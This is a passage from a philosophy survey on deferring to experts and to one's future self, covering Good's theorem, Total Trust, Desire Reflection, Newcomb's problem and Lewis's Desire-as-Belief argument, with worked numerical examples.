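The idea of judging opinions by the decisions they lead to is older than the literature on modest experts. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who maximises expected utility and conditionalizes never expects to do worse by collecting free information before she decides. Suppose she will learn which of the propositions E₁, E₂ and so on is true, and then choose among her options. For each possible answer, she will pick the option that is best given that answer. Any option she could choose now would be only one of the candidates each time, so

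the average of (the best expected utility given each E) ≥ the best of (each option's average expected utility).

The right-hand side is what she expects to get by deciding now. For the picnic, that is 7, and the left-hand side is 8, the value Nora expects if she lets the barometer reading guide her choice. The expected gain is positive whenever the answer might change her choice to a better one.

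Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Scholars already knew of an unpublished version by Frank Ramsey. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, points to a stronger result from the 1950s. The statistician David Blackwell showed that when experiments always tell you exactly which of their possible results occurred, a more informative experiment is at least as good in expectation for every decision.

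The proof assumes, among other things, that the information is free and that collecting it doesn't affect how the options turn out. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" without the proof's assumptions. For example, if Nora's friends cancel the picnic whenever they catch her checking the barometer, she may do better not to look.

In these terms, Good's theorem is about letting an expert decide, where the expert is the same person after she has seen the evidence. Good's learner knows exactly what she has learned, so her later self is not modest. The economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that the result still holds under some kinds of uncertainty about what one has learned. Dorst treated a person's own evidence as the expert and argued that Trust holds exactly when she should always prefer to use free evidence. That equivalence holds in models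 where all her uncertainty about the right credence comes from uncertainty about what her evidence is. Total Trust extends the equivalence to experts of any kind.

With modest experts, Blackwell's result about better information can fail. In an example of Weatherson's, three worlds are equally likely, and two experts each decide whether to take a bet:

| World | The bet pays | Worlds the less informed expert leaves open | Worlds the better informed expert leaves open |
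|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −6 | 3 | 3 |

The less informed expert takes the bet in worlds 1 and 2, for an expected return of 4. The more informed expert never leaves open more possibilities than she does, but in world 1 he is too worried about world 3 to bet, so his expected return is 3. Both do better than someone who always takes the bet, whose expected return is 2.

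These results also bear on the betting argument for Reflection. Suppose a bookmaker can offer you two fixed sets of options, one now and one later, and you can decline either one. According to Dorst and colleagues, he can guarantee that you lose if and only if there is some decision you would not let your later self make for you. So you can expect to become modest without exposing yourself to a sure loss of this kind. A bookmaker who adjusts his prices to your later credences may still be able to profit, but Dorst and colleagues doubt that this would show you to be irrational.

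### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

Someone who cares only about the truth might have a different reason to prefer the expert's opinions, namely that she expects them to be more accurate. An inaccuracy measure makes this precise by assigning each estimate a penalty that depends on the true value of the quantity. The measure is proper if everyone who uses it expects her own estimate to have a lower penalty than any other particular number. Squared error is proper. If Nora's credence in rain is 0.3, she expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 for announcing 0.3, and more for anything else. Absolute error is not proper, because she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 0.3 and only 0.3 for announcing 0.

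Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert about a quantity if and only if, by every proper measure of accuracy, you expect her estimate of it to be at least as accurate as yours. If the two estimates might differ, you must expect hers to be strictly more accurate. In the case of Bob and Carol, Nora's credence of 0.5 that Bob is better has a squared error of 0.25 whoever is better. The expert's credence has a squared error of 0.04 if Bob is better and 0.01 if Carol is.

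The phrase "every proper measure" matters because someone can expect an expert to be more accurate than herself by one proper measure and less accurate by another. Suppose Nora's credence in a storm is 0.2, and she knows that the expert will be certain of a storm if one is coming and will otherwise give it 0.4. (This simplifies an example from the same paper.) By squared error, she expects a penalty of 0.128 for the expert and 0.16 for herself. But she knows in advance that the expert's credence will be at least 0.4, and hers is 0.2, so she does not totally trust the expert. She would also be wrong to let the expert make decisions for her. If someone offers a ticket for $0.30 that pays $1 in a storm, the expert will always buy it, and Nora expects to lose $0.10. By a proper measure that mostly penalises being on the wrong side of 0.3, she expects to be more accurate than the expert.

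Some philosophers think that squared error is the only reasonable way to measure inaccuracy. On their view, Total Trust still implies that you expect the expert to be more accurate, but expecting the expert to be more accurate no longer implies Total Trust. Dorst and colleagues take this as a reason to accept many measures, since it seems natural that people prefer an expert's decisions because they expect the expert's opinions to be closer to the truth. That argument will not persuade someone who has independent reasons to use only squared error.

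The original proof deals with one quantity at a time. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a direct proof for a person's opinions as a whole, using a measure devised by Jason Konek that covers every possible gamble on the worlds. A person errs if she finds a losing gamble acceptable or a winning one unacceptable. Her penalty is a weighted sum of the amounts lost or missed. Molinari proves that you totally trust an expert if and only if, for every weighting that meets Konek's conditions, you expect her penalty to be no higher than yours. This brings accuracy very close to delegation, because the penalties are the losses and missed gains from bad decisions about bets.

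### One topic at a time

Nora trusts the forecaster about the weather but not about old bananas. Total Trust can likewise be limited to quantities that depend only on the weather. The accuracy theorem applies to one quantity at a time, so it still holds under this limit. For delegation, only one direction of the equivalence has been proved. If you would let the expert make any decision whose outcome depends only on the topic, then you totally trust her about that topic. Dorst and colleagues conjecture the converse.

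When deference is limited to one topic, Total Trust and the old expert rule can differ even if the expert has no doubts about herself. Suppose there are four equally likely cases. In the first, it rains and the forecaster is certain of rain. In the second, it stays dry and she is certain it will stay dry. In the other two, her credence in rain is 0.6, and it rains in one of them. If Nora learns that the forecaster's credence is exactly 0.6, her own should be 0.5, so the expert rule fails. But if Nora learns that it is at least 0.6, her own should be 2/3, and if she learns that it is at most 0.6, her own should be 1/3. Total Trust is satisfied because 2/3 is at least 0.6 and 1/3 is at most 0.6.

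Nora should therefore let this forecaster bet for her, even though she knows that the 0.6 is too high. Suppose a ticket costs $0.55 and pays $1 if it rains. Nora would not buy it herself, because her credence is 0.5. The forecaster buys it in three of the four cases. Nora gains $0.45 when the forecaster is certain of rain and loses $0.05 on average when the forecaster's credence is 0.6, so she expects to gain about $0.09. She would do better to hear the forecast and then decide, because she could refuse the ticket at 0.6 and expect about $0.11. If she followed the expert rule, she would copy the forecaster's number without correcting it.

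### Infinitely many possibilities

The proofs assume finitely many worlds. Weatherson shows that without this assumption, Total Trust doesn't always make it rational to delegate, and the converse can fail too. In one example, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes n flips, the expert learns only that it took at least n. She can bet that it took more than k flips, for any whole number k, and the prize doubles each time k goes up by one. She can maximise her expected payoff by always betting that it took more than n flips, but then she never wins, because it took exactly n. Nora would do better to pick any one of the bets herself, even though she totally trusts this expert.

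In a second example, Nora would let the expert make any decision, yet she does not totally trust the expert. The only reason is a world with probability zero, in which the coin never lands tails. Weatherson grants that the models may be poor idealisations. The first example relies on prizes that grow without limit, which cause paradoxes elsewhere in decision theory. But he does not think the models are poor just because people are finite, since it can be simpler to model someone as thinking about a circle than about a polygon with a vast number of sides.

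### Whose utilities?

The delegation theorem assumes that the expert decides using the deferring person's utilities. Herrmann and colleagues state this assumption when they apply the theorem to AI agents, and add that Total Trust is rare in practice.

Letting the expert choose can go badly if her utilities differ from Nora's, even if everyone's credences stay the same. Suppose Bob and Carol both want a quiet summer, so each writes down the other's name to avoid being hired. As before, if Bob is the better forecaster, he is 80% confident that he is, and if Carol is, she is 90% confident that she is. Nora still totally trusts the better forecaster's credences and expects them to be more accurate than her own. But if she lets that person choose, she hires the worse forecaster and gets 0, when she could have had 6 by hiring neither. How far an expert's utilities can differ from one's own before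 delegating stops being worthwhile is a separate question.

Under Total Trust, Nora should follow the expert's estimate of how much utility Nora will get from hiring Bob. But the expert calculates that estimate from her own credences about who is better and the utilities of 10, 6 and 0 that Nora supplied. The theorem gives Nora no reason to change those utilities if the expert thinks a good forecaster is worth less than Nora supposes.

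## Does the rule hold for desires when only information changes?

Learning something can change what a person wants, even if she still cares about exactly the same things. Nora's picnic will be worth 3 to her if she finds that the barometer has fallen, which she thinks has a probability of 1/3, and 9 if she finds that it has held. The value she expects the picnic to have for her after she checks is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 9 = 7, which is what it is worth to her now.

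Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, proposed that desires should always match in this way. Write V(A) for how desirable A is to a person now, and V_P(A) for how desirable it will be to her later, when her credences are P. He called the rule Desire Reflection:

V(A) = E_C(V_P(A)).

A rational person's desire for A should equal her present estimate of her later desire for it. Arntzenius's title refers to Piaf because of her song about regretting nothing. He drew from the song the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and he offered the equation as a version of it.

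The rule allows for foreseeable changes of taste. You may prefer the taste of bananas today and know that tomorrow you will prefer the taste of oranges. But the rule forbids preferring, today, to be given a banana for tomorrow's lunch when you know that tomorrow morning you will prefer to be given an orange. If you foresee the change of taste and want to enjoy your lunch, you should already want the orange.

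The equation also assumes that desires at two times can be measured on one scale. If desirabilities only represent a person's preferences at a given time, there may be no fact about whether she wants coffee as much on Friday as she did on Monday. Arntzenius takes no side and requires only that some permissible choice of scales make the equation true.

### Coffee, juice and a friend's advice

Arntzenius's first argument resembles the betting argument for Reflection. In the example, a merchant outside your door gives you orange juice every morning unless you change the order. Today you would pay 10 cents to switch the order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to switch it back to juice. If the merchant sells you both switches, you end up with the juice you would have had anyway and are 20 cents poorer.

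Arntzenius concedes that you could see this coming and refuse the first trade. He still finds the foreseeable reversal worrying, just as it is worrying to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if you are too shrewd to trade in a circle. But the argument rules out less than the equation does. The merchant profits because your ranking of two drinks reverses, while the equation also rules out any expected change in how desirable a single thing is.

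For the rest of his paper, Arntzenius needs only Weak Desire Reflection, which says that conditionalizing on evidence should not by itself lead you to violate Desire Reflection. He supports it by imagining a friend who started with the same credences and utilities as you and has since learned more. The friend may not share what he learned, but he can advise you how to act. Surely you should take his advice. A future self who differs from you only in having learned more is in the same position, so you should trust her assessment of your options too. Hall would call both the friend and the future self database experts.

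### Newcomb's problem

Whether the weak rule holds depends on what desirability is. So far this report has used the V of evidential decision theory, the view that you should choose the option with the highest V. That is the option you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen.

Arntzenius tests this view on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in 1969. Mary can take box A alone ("one-boxing") or boxes A and B together ("two-boxing"). Box B contains $1. A predictor has put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Mary thinks he is 90% reliable, whichever she chooses. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility,

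V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9,

V(two-boxing) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.

Suppose Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later someone will read it and hand over the money. In the meantime she sees what is in the boxes, and by then she is not quite certain what she typed.

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Before she looks | 9 | 2 |
| After seeing $10 in box A | 10 | 11 |
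| After seeing nothing in box A | 0 | 1 |

She knows that, whatever she sees, she will then prefer two-boxing by 1, yet she now prefers one-boxing by 7. So she violates Weak Desire Reflection. The violation doesn't depend on her memory lapse. Arntzenius notes that she could instead share a bank account with Rosie, who makes the choice, and be unsure throughout what Rosie did.

The reason lies in the weights. Let E range over the things she might see. Then

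V(A) = the sum, over all E, of C(E | A) × V(A and E),

E_C(V_P(A)) = the sum, over all E, of C(E) × V(A and E).

An agent's present desire for an option weights each thing she might see by its probability given that option, while her estimate of her later desire weights it by its plain probability. The two agree for Nora because going on a picnic is no evidence about the barometer. They differ for Mary because her choice is strong evidence about box A. Her credence that box A is full, given that she two-boxes, is 0.1. Once she has looked, that credence will be either 1 or 0, and if she is equally likely to take one box or both, she expects it to average 0.5. Reflection allows this because it requires only that unconditional credences match their expected later values.

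If Mary's friend has looked in the boxes, he will advise her to take both, whatever he saw. An evidentialist can answer that, for Mary, following this advice would be a sign that box A is empty. For the same reason, she would not want to look before choosing if the predictor had foreseen that she would look. After looking, she would take both boxes and probably get only $1. Good's theorem about free information doesn't cover this case, because for her, looking would itself be a sign of what the boxes hold.

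### Why causal decision theory keeps the rule

Causal decision theorists think that Mary should ask what her choice would bring about, and ignore what it would be a sign of. In Lewis's formulation, she first lists the causal situations she might be in, each of which settles how outcomes depend on what she does. She then averages the value of an option over those situations K, using her unconditional credences in them:

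CU(A) = the sum, over all K, of C(K) × V(A and K).

In Newcomb's problem the situations are "box A is full" and "box A is empty". Two-boxing is better by 1 in both, so its causal utility (CU) is higher by 1 whatever Mary's credences are. If she thinks the two situations are equally likely, one-boxing has a CU of 5 and two-boxing has a CU of 6. After she looks, these will be 10 and 11 if box A is full, or 0 and 1 if it is empty, so the averages are again 5 and 6.

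Arntzenius's general proof starts with the case where an act A and a causal situation K together fix the outcome. No information can then change V(A and K), so information can change only the agent's credence in each situation. By Reflection, her expected later credence in each situation equals her present one, so her expected later causal utility equals her present causal utility. If the world is chancy, an act and a situation may fix only the chances of the outcomes. By Lewis's Principal Principle, her credences then match those chances, and the rule holds for any information she could get about the world up to the time she acts.

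Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, distinguish causal from evidential decision theory using an option's "actual value", the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. Causal utility is her estimate of that value, and evidential desirability is her estimate of it on the supposition that she chooses the option. Only causal utility, the unconditional estimate, must match the average of the later estimates she expects to have.

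A person can follow the rule and still decide badly. Harry is 90% confident that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins him $1 or loses him $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins him $2 or loses him $1. If he divides the possibilities into "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", the first bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 and the second −$0.70. But if he divides them into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is better by $1 in each, so he will choose it and lose 70 cents on average. This breaks no rule about expected later desires. Arntzenius proposes using situations that are normally uncorrelated with the choice. He makes an exception for Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the boxes do correlate with the choice, and an evidentialist will think that this exception assumes what Arntzenius set out to show.

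### Who ends up richer

Evidentialists also reply, more bluntly, that one-boxers predictably make more money than causal decision theorists. Arntzenius answers with another series of baseball bets. Before each one, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it. If she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 on the Red Sox than $2 on the Yankees, and if she is going to win, she would rather win $2 on the Red Sox than $1 on the Yankees. As an evidentialist, she always bets on the Red Sox, and over many games she loses heavily. A causal decision theorist ignores the announcements and makes a profit. Ahmed and Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages returns over the wrong population of acts.

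Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a different case. A player sees how a coin has landed and announces "up" or "down", and then a demon who has predicted her strategy guesses how it landed. An evidentialist's announcements reveal how the coin landed, and she averages 42. A follower of Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory always announces "up", so the demon has to guess blindly, and she averages 127. Most of her average comes from a single prize of 400. If that prize were below 60, the evidentialist would do better on average, even though the prize makes no difference to the one choice on which the two players disagree. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently use the argument from riches.

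Weatherson also discusses an example by Ian Wells that bears more directly on deferring to a later self. In a two-step game, an evidentialist foresees that her second choice will be one that looks bad from the first step, so she pays to prevent herself from making it. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, replied that it is unfair to compare her with a causal decision theorist, who has different evidence at the first step about what she will do later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer thinks she is facing a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. If the difference in evidence makes Wells's comparison unfair, it also undermines the original argument for one-boxing, which compares how rich one-boxers and two-boxers end up.

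### A lottery without a predictor

In a 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubted that breaking Desire Reflection is a fault. He imagined Mary deciding whether to buy a $1 lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she has a 0.0001 chance of winning even if she doesn't buy one. By the time she learns whether she has won, she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket.

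| | Buying | Not buying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | $499 | $0.10 |
| After learning that she won | $999 | $1,000 |
| After learning that she lost | −$1 | $0 |

Whatever she learns, she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, because she will either have the prize or not, and a ticket costs $1. If she is confident that she will buy, she thinks she has about a 50% chance of winning, so she expects not buying to have a desirability of about 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 later. Its present desirability is 10 cents. She violates Desire Reflection by a wide margin, yet she should obviously buy the ticket, and Schwarz finds no mistake in her attitudes. He concludes that it is "perfectly okay" to do things you are certain you will later hope you didn't do.

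A different rule survives the lottery. Van Fraassen's rule for belief was conditional, and its counterpart for desire is

V(A | V_P(A) = x) = x,

where V(A | B) is the desirability of A and B together. On the supposition that your later desire for A will be x, your desire for it should be x now. Schwarz derives this from Reflection for belief, assuming that the later desire is a rational response to new evidence. The reasoning is the same as for the red and hazy skies, with V(A and E) in place of the credence in A given E. In the lottery, Mary's later desire for not having bought will be $1,000 only if she wins. The desirability of winning without a ticket is $1,000, so the conditional rule holds.

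The rule about averages follows from the conditional rule for credences but not for desires, because the weights differ for desires, as they did in Newcomb's problem.

The lottery example undermines Arntzenius's case against evidentialists, since it shows that someone can break his rule about V and be perfectly rational. The example does not undermine the rule about causal utility. When Mary learns that she has won, she can be almost sure that she bought a ticket and that she would have won nothing without one. The causal utility of not buying stays near zero, and she is glad that she bought. But evidentialists, who do not think causal utility should guide choice, will not be troubled that only causal utility obeys the rule.

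### Preferring news and preferring to act

In *Preference Reflection* (2021), Schwarz returns to the argument from the friend's advice and finds it persuasive. The principle behind it, which he calls General Preference Reflection, is that if you prefer A to B conditional on each possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B. If preferring A means that A would be more welcome news, the lottery refutes the principle. If it means that A is more worth choosing, he thinks the principle is still highly plausible.

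He supports the principle with a case in which you register a choice, learn the answer to the question, and may then pay a small fee to change your mind. Someone who breaks the principle would most like to choose A and stick with it, but she can't carry out that plan, because she will pay to switch to B whatever she learns. He also considers a special case in which the question covers all the relevant facts. In that case, if you know that A is objectively better than B, you should prefer A. Spencer and Wells pointed out that this directly supports two-boxing. Ahmed denies that any choice is objectively right.

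Ahmed also has a counterexample to the general principle, which Schwarz retells. You can spend your money on armour for tomorrow's battle or on drink, and you should buy the armour because it would greatly improve your chance of surviving. But suppose a time-traveller first tells you whether you will survive. If you are going to die, the armour is a waste, and if you are going to live, you don't need it. So you would prefer the drink on either answer, although you prefer the armour now.

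Schwarz rejects the first half of this reasoning. Suppose you learn that you will die and decide to go without armour. You should then think it likely that you will die from a blow the armour would have stopped, so your decision looks like a mistake. If you decide to buy the armour, that also looks like a mistake, because you will die wearing it and could at least have had the drink. Since neither decision is stable, you have no settled preference for the drink after learning that you will die, and the example does not refute the principle. However, Schwarz suspects that people will disagree about the armour as they do about Newcomb's problem, in which case the example would not settle whether the principle holds.

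He adds that a proof that causal decision theory always obeys General Preference Reflection would be useful, since he can no longer find the one he vaguely remembers. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* discusses a similar principle that applies only to questions whose answers do not causally depend on the choice. Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies that principle, but Gallow argues that, given some minimal assumptions, it leads to unstable decisions like the one about the armour.

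### Choosing what you will regret

Causal decision theory, which Arntzenius defends, can also make decisions unstable. In an example by Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath, but a 90% chance conditional on pressing the button. The causal utility of pressing is 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so he decides to press. Once he is sure that he will, his credence that he is a psychopath should rise to 0.9, and the causal utility of pressing falls to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89 (Arntzenius prints −80). If he decides against it instead, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath and wishes he were going to press, so he regrets either decision as soon as he makes it.

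Arntzenius proposes that Johnny should adjust his credence that he will press, bit by bit, until the two options look equally good. This happens when he is about 10% confident that he will press and about 9% confident that he is a psychopath. Arntzenius admits it is odd that, on this view, rational deliberation ends in credences about what one will do, and decision theory evaluates those credences rather than the acts.

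In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce takes a similar view of the deliberation but a different view of the regret. He argues that causal decision theory gets Egan's cases right so long as people process all the available information about what their acts would cause before they commit to one. Someone in Johnny's position may then rationally choose an act that she knows she will regret.

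Spencer and Wells describe a case that makes this easier to accept, although they use it against causal decision theory. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has put $100 in the other box if he expected her to take a box, and $50 in each box if he expected her to take the envelope. If she takes the envelope, she will probably find that either box contained $10 more. Spencer and Wells still think she is rationally required to take it, and most people would probably agree, since whichever box she chose would probably be empty. Causal decision theory never recommends the envelope, because the causal utilities of the two boxes always add up to 100, which means at least one box is worth 50 or more.

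If this is right, Piaf's maxim is too strong as a general test of rationality. You can foresee that you will wish you had acted differently without having a better-informed adviser who can tell you now which alternative to take.

### Why fixed values matter

The rules that survive all assume that, after the later self learns E, the desirability of A for her is the present desirability of A and E together. This holds only if she still has her present utilities. Her later verdict on an option is then an estimate, made with better information, of a quantity defined by those utilities. The rules for belief already cover estimates, so they carry over to desires when only her beliefs change.

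Suppose instead that by Friday Nora will value a dry picnic at 8 rather than 10. The picnic will then be worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to her if the barometer falls and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 if it holds, which averages 5.6. Her present value for it is 7. The difference of 1.4 comes entirely from the change in how much she values a dry picnic, so no barometer reading would help her decide whether to want the picnic less today.

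## Why can desire not simply be belief about what is good?

If wanting a picnic were the same as believing it would be good, Nora's change of taste by Friday would be a change in belief. She might have good reasons for it, just as she might for changing her mind about rain.

On that view, nobody would need separate rules for deferring about desires. If a person's desire for A always equals her credence that A is good, she can apply the expert rule to the claim that A is good:

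C(A is good | P(A is good) = x) = x.

If her desires and the expert's both equal their credences about what is good, then on learning that he desires A to degree x, she should desire A to degree x herself. Reflection would apply in the same way to her own future desires, and Total Trust would apply to the desires of a modest expert. But David Lewis proved that desire cannot be equated with belief in this way, given assumptions he considered central to decision theory.

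### Hume's picture and its rival

Lewis was defending a view that goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II* (1996), Lewis took Hume to mean that people act to get what they value, and that their credences only guide them towards it. Nora's credences settle how likely a dry day is, but not how much a dry picnic is worth to her.

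Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988) begins with a case that seems to count against Hume. Your department must hire either Neiss, an old friend who is pleasant and fair-minded, or Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean concludes that a belief about what is good has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replied that some desires are warm and others are cold. You would enjoy having Neiss as a colleague and feel no such enthusiasm about hiring the best candidate, but you still want to hire the best candidate.

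The anti-Humean can accept this and still claim that the cold desire is just the belief, or at least that nobody could have the belief without the desire. Lewis set out to refute a precise version of that claim.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, read the thesis that desire is belief about what is good as a claim about rational people only, since ordinary people often want things that they think are bad. On this reading, Humeans could accept it too, because they deny that beliefs and desires are necessarily connected in everyone, but not that rationality requires some of them to go together. It would also appeal to people who think that value depends on what each person wants. They could replace "A is good" with "A would satisfy my considered desires". A refutation would therefore be a problem for these people and for Humeans who accept the thesis, as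 well as for Lewis's opponents.

### The Desire-as-Belief thesis

Lewis called the precise version Desire-as-Belief. For any proposition A, and for any rational person,

V(A) = C(A is good).

A rational person desires A exactly as strongly as she believes that A is good. Credences lie between 0 and 1, so desirabilities must too. Any utilities with an upper and a lower limit can be rescaled to fit this range, because the scale for utility is arbitrary. For example, dividing Nora's utilities by ten gives 1 for a dry picnic, 0 for a wet one and 0.6 for a day at home. The simplest version of this view also treats goodness as all or nothing.

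The V in this equation is the evidential one, although Lewis preferred causal decision theory as a guide to choice. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that he wanted to measure how desirable a state of affairs is, not how sensible it would be to choose an act. Winning a million dollars is highly desirable even for someone who can do nothing to bring it about.

The equation can hold for Nora's picnic and then fail. Suppose "the picnic is good" just means that the day will be dry. Her credence in a dry day is 0.7, and on the new scale the picnic's desirability is also 0.7. But if her friend calls off the picnic whenever the barometer falls, the news that the picnic is on has a desirability of 0.9, while her credence in a dry day is still 0.7. Lewis's proof applies to every proposition that "the picnic is good" could mean, including the subtler ones an anti-Humean would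 insist on.

### The short proof

The 1996 proof compares a person's state of mind before and after she learns that A is true. V_A stands for her desirabilities after she has learned A and nothing else. She updates by conditionalizing, so her credence that A is good becomes C(A is good | A).

1. V_A(A) = V(A). This is Invariance, the assumption that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is.
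2. V(A) = C(A is good). This is Desire-as-Belief, applied before she learns A.
3. V_A(A) = C(A is good | A). This is Desire-as-Belief again, applied after she learns A.
4. C(A is good | A) = C(A is good). This follows from the first three lines.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, derives Invariance from the definition of desirability. V(A) is an average of utilities weighted by credence given A. Learning A doesn't change a person's credences given A, so the weights stay the same. If the utilities also stay the same, so does the average. Before Nora hears that the picnic is on, its being on has a desirability of 0.9 for her. After she hears it, her credence in a dry picnic is 0.9, so the desirability is still 0.9.

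The derivation assumes that learning never changes the utility of a complete outcome. That might seem doubtful if a person's utilities depend on her opinions about what is good, since she can revise those opinions. Lewis answered in 1988 that a complete outcome settles every relevant question, including what is good. He asked how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer terrible pain forever. He thought he had to say that it would be good. His opinion that pain is not good led him to give that possibility almost no credence, but it didn't affect the value he assigned to it.

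According to the fourth line, A and "A is good" must be independent, so learning A can never make anyone more or less confident that A is good. This is true for some credences. Nora, for example, may think that whether the picnic goes ahead has no bearing on whether it would be good. But the thesis applies to every rational state of mind, so the independence must still hold whatever she learns next.

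### Four equally likely possibilities

Suppose that Nora is completely unsure whether the picnic will go ahead and whether it would be good, and considers the two questions unrelated:

| | The picnic would be good | The picnic would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| It goes ahead | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| It does not go ahead | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Her credence that the picnic would be good is 1/2, and her credence that it would be good given that it goes ahead is also 1/2.

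Nora's friend has promised to call by noon if the picnic is off and would have been no good anyway. Noon passes without a call. If Nora is sure that her friend would have kept the promise, she has learned only that the picnic goes ahead or would be good. This eliminates the bottom right possibility and leaves three that are equally likely. The picnic would be good in two of them, so her credence that it would be good rises to 2/3. It goes ahead in two of them and would be good in one of those two, so her credence that it would be good, given that it goes ahead, is still 1/2.

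Her desire for the picnic to go ahead should not have changed either. That desire depends only on what she thinks will happen if it goes ahead, and the silent phone gives her no information about that. But Desire-as-Belief implies that her desire should have risen from 1/2 to 2/3.

Other news can break the independence too:

| What Nora learns | Credence that the picnic would be good | The same credence, given that it goes ahead |
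|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It goes ahead or would be good | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| It will not both go ahead and be good | 1/3 | 0 |
| It does not go ahead or would be good | 2/3 | 1 |

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use the third row, where Nora is certain that the picnic will be no good if it goes ahead. Desire-as-Belief still requires her to desire it to degree 1/3, because it might have been good if it had gone ahead. Hájek and Pettit point out that either side of the equation can be much larger than the other, which also rules out the weaker claims that desire is nearly equal to the belief or proportional to it.

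Mary's position in Newcomb's problem also leads to this conclusion. If Rosie makes the choice and Mary thinks her equally likely to take one box or both, one-boxing has a desirability of 9 for Mary now and an expected desirability of 5 after she looks in box A. If desirability were Mary's credence in some fixed proposition, Reflection would require these two numbers to be equal on any fixed scale.

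Critics have challenged several steps of Lewis's proof. Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. Williams doubts that every proposition is one a person could rationally learn without learning anything else. Campbell (2017) objects in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that the table of four possibilities already assumes the thesis is false.

### Who could still satisfy the thesis

Lewis said that the thesis fails "except in trivial cases". *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Costa, Collins and Levi 1995) names those cases in its title. Its result also relies on Invariance. A short argument shows why the thesis holds only in those cases.

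Suppose Nora is unsure whether A is true and unsure whether A is good. If the two are independent, she gives some credence to each of the four combinations, and learning "A or A is good" will make them dependent. The thesis can therefore remain true whatever she learns only if, for each A she is unsure of, she is already certain that A is good or certain that it is not. Each such A then has a desirability of 1 or 0.

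Now suppose that she takes at least three outcomes seriously, and that one has a desirability of 1 and another 0. The desirability of the proposition that one of those two will happen is strictly between 0 and 1, because it is an average of theirs. But she is unsure of that proposition too, so the thesis requires its desirability to be 1 or 0. To satisfy the thesis, she must either value all the outcomes equally or take no more than two of them seriously.

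John Collins had proved in 1988 that a version of the thesis without numbers conflicts with plausible rules for revising beliefs. The last row of the table suggests how. Suppose that a person either accepts a claim or doesn't, and that she wants A exactly when she accepts that A is good. Nora learns that the organiser will cancel the picnic if it would be no good. She doesn't yet accept that it would be good, because the organiser may be about to cancel it, so she doesn't want it to go ahead. If she then learns that it is going ahead, she can work out that it will be good, so she must now want it to go ahead. Invariance forbids this change, because it came from learning that the picnic is going ahead.

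### The 1988 argument and grades of goodness

Lewis's first proof used a kind of learning that leaves a person uncertain. Nora might half hear a message on a bad line, which makes some possibilities more likely and others less likely without ruling any out. Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If experience changes a person's credences in the members E of a partition, her new credence in any proposition X should be

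the sum, over all E, of C(X | E) × (her new credence in E).

Suppose the half-heard message changes Nora's credence that the picnic will go ahead and be good from 1/4 to y. The other three possibilities share the rest equally, so each gets (1 − y)/3. Suppose too that she values a picnic at 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not. Then

C(the picnic would be good) = y + (1 − y)/3 = (1 + 2y)/3,

V(the picnic goes ahead) = y / (y + (1 − y)/3) = 3y/(1 + 2y).

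The credence and the desirability are both 1/2 when y is 1/4, as they were before the message. If the message raises y to 1/2, the credence becomes 2/3 and the desirability 3/4. Plotted against y, the credence is a straight line and the desirability is a curve, and they are equal only when y is 1/4 or 1. Lewis's general proof works the same way, as Hájek and Pettit describe it. When credences shift, the credence that A is good changes linearly, but the desirability of A changes as one linear function divided by another, so the two cannot stay equal except in trivial cases.

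By 1996 Lewis considered this proof "needlessly complicated". However, Bradley and Stefánsson note that it needs Invariance only for complete outcomes, which is a narrower assumption.

Treating goodness as all or nothing is obviously unrealistic, and in 1988 Lewis also covered goodness that comes in grades. The thesis then becomes

V(A) = the sum, over all grades g, of g × C(A is good to degree g).

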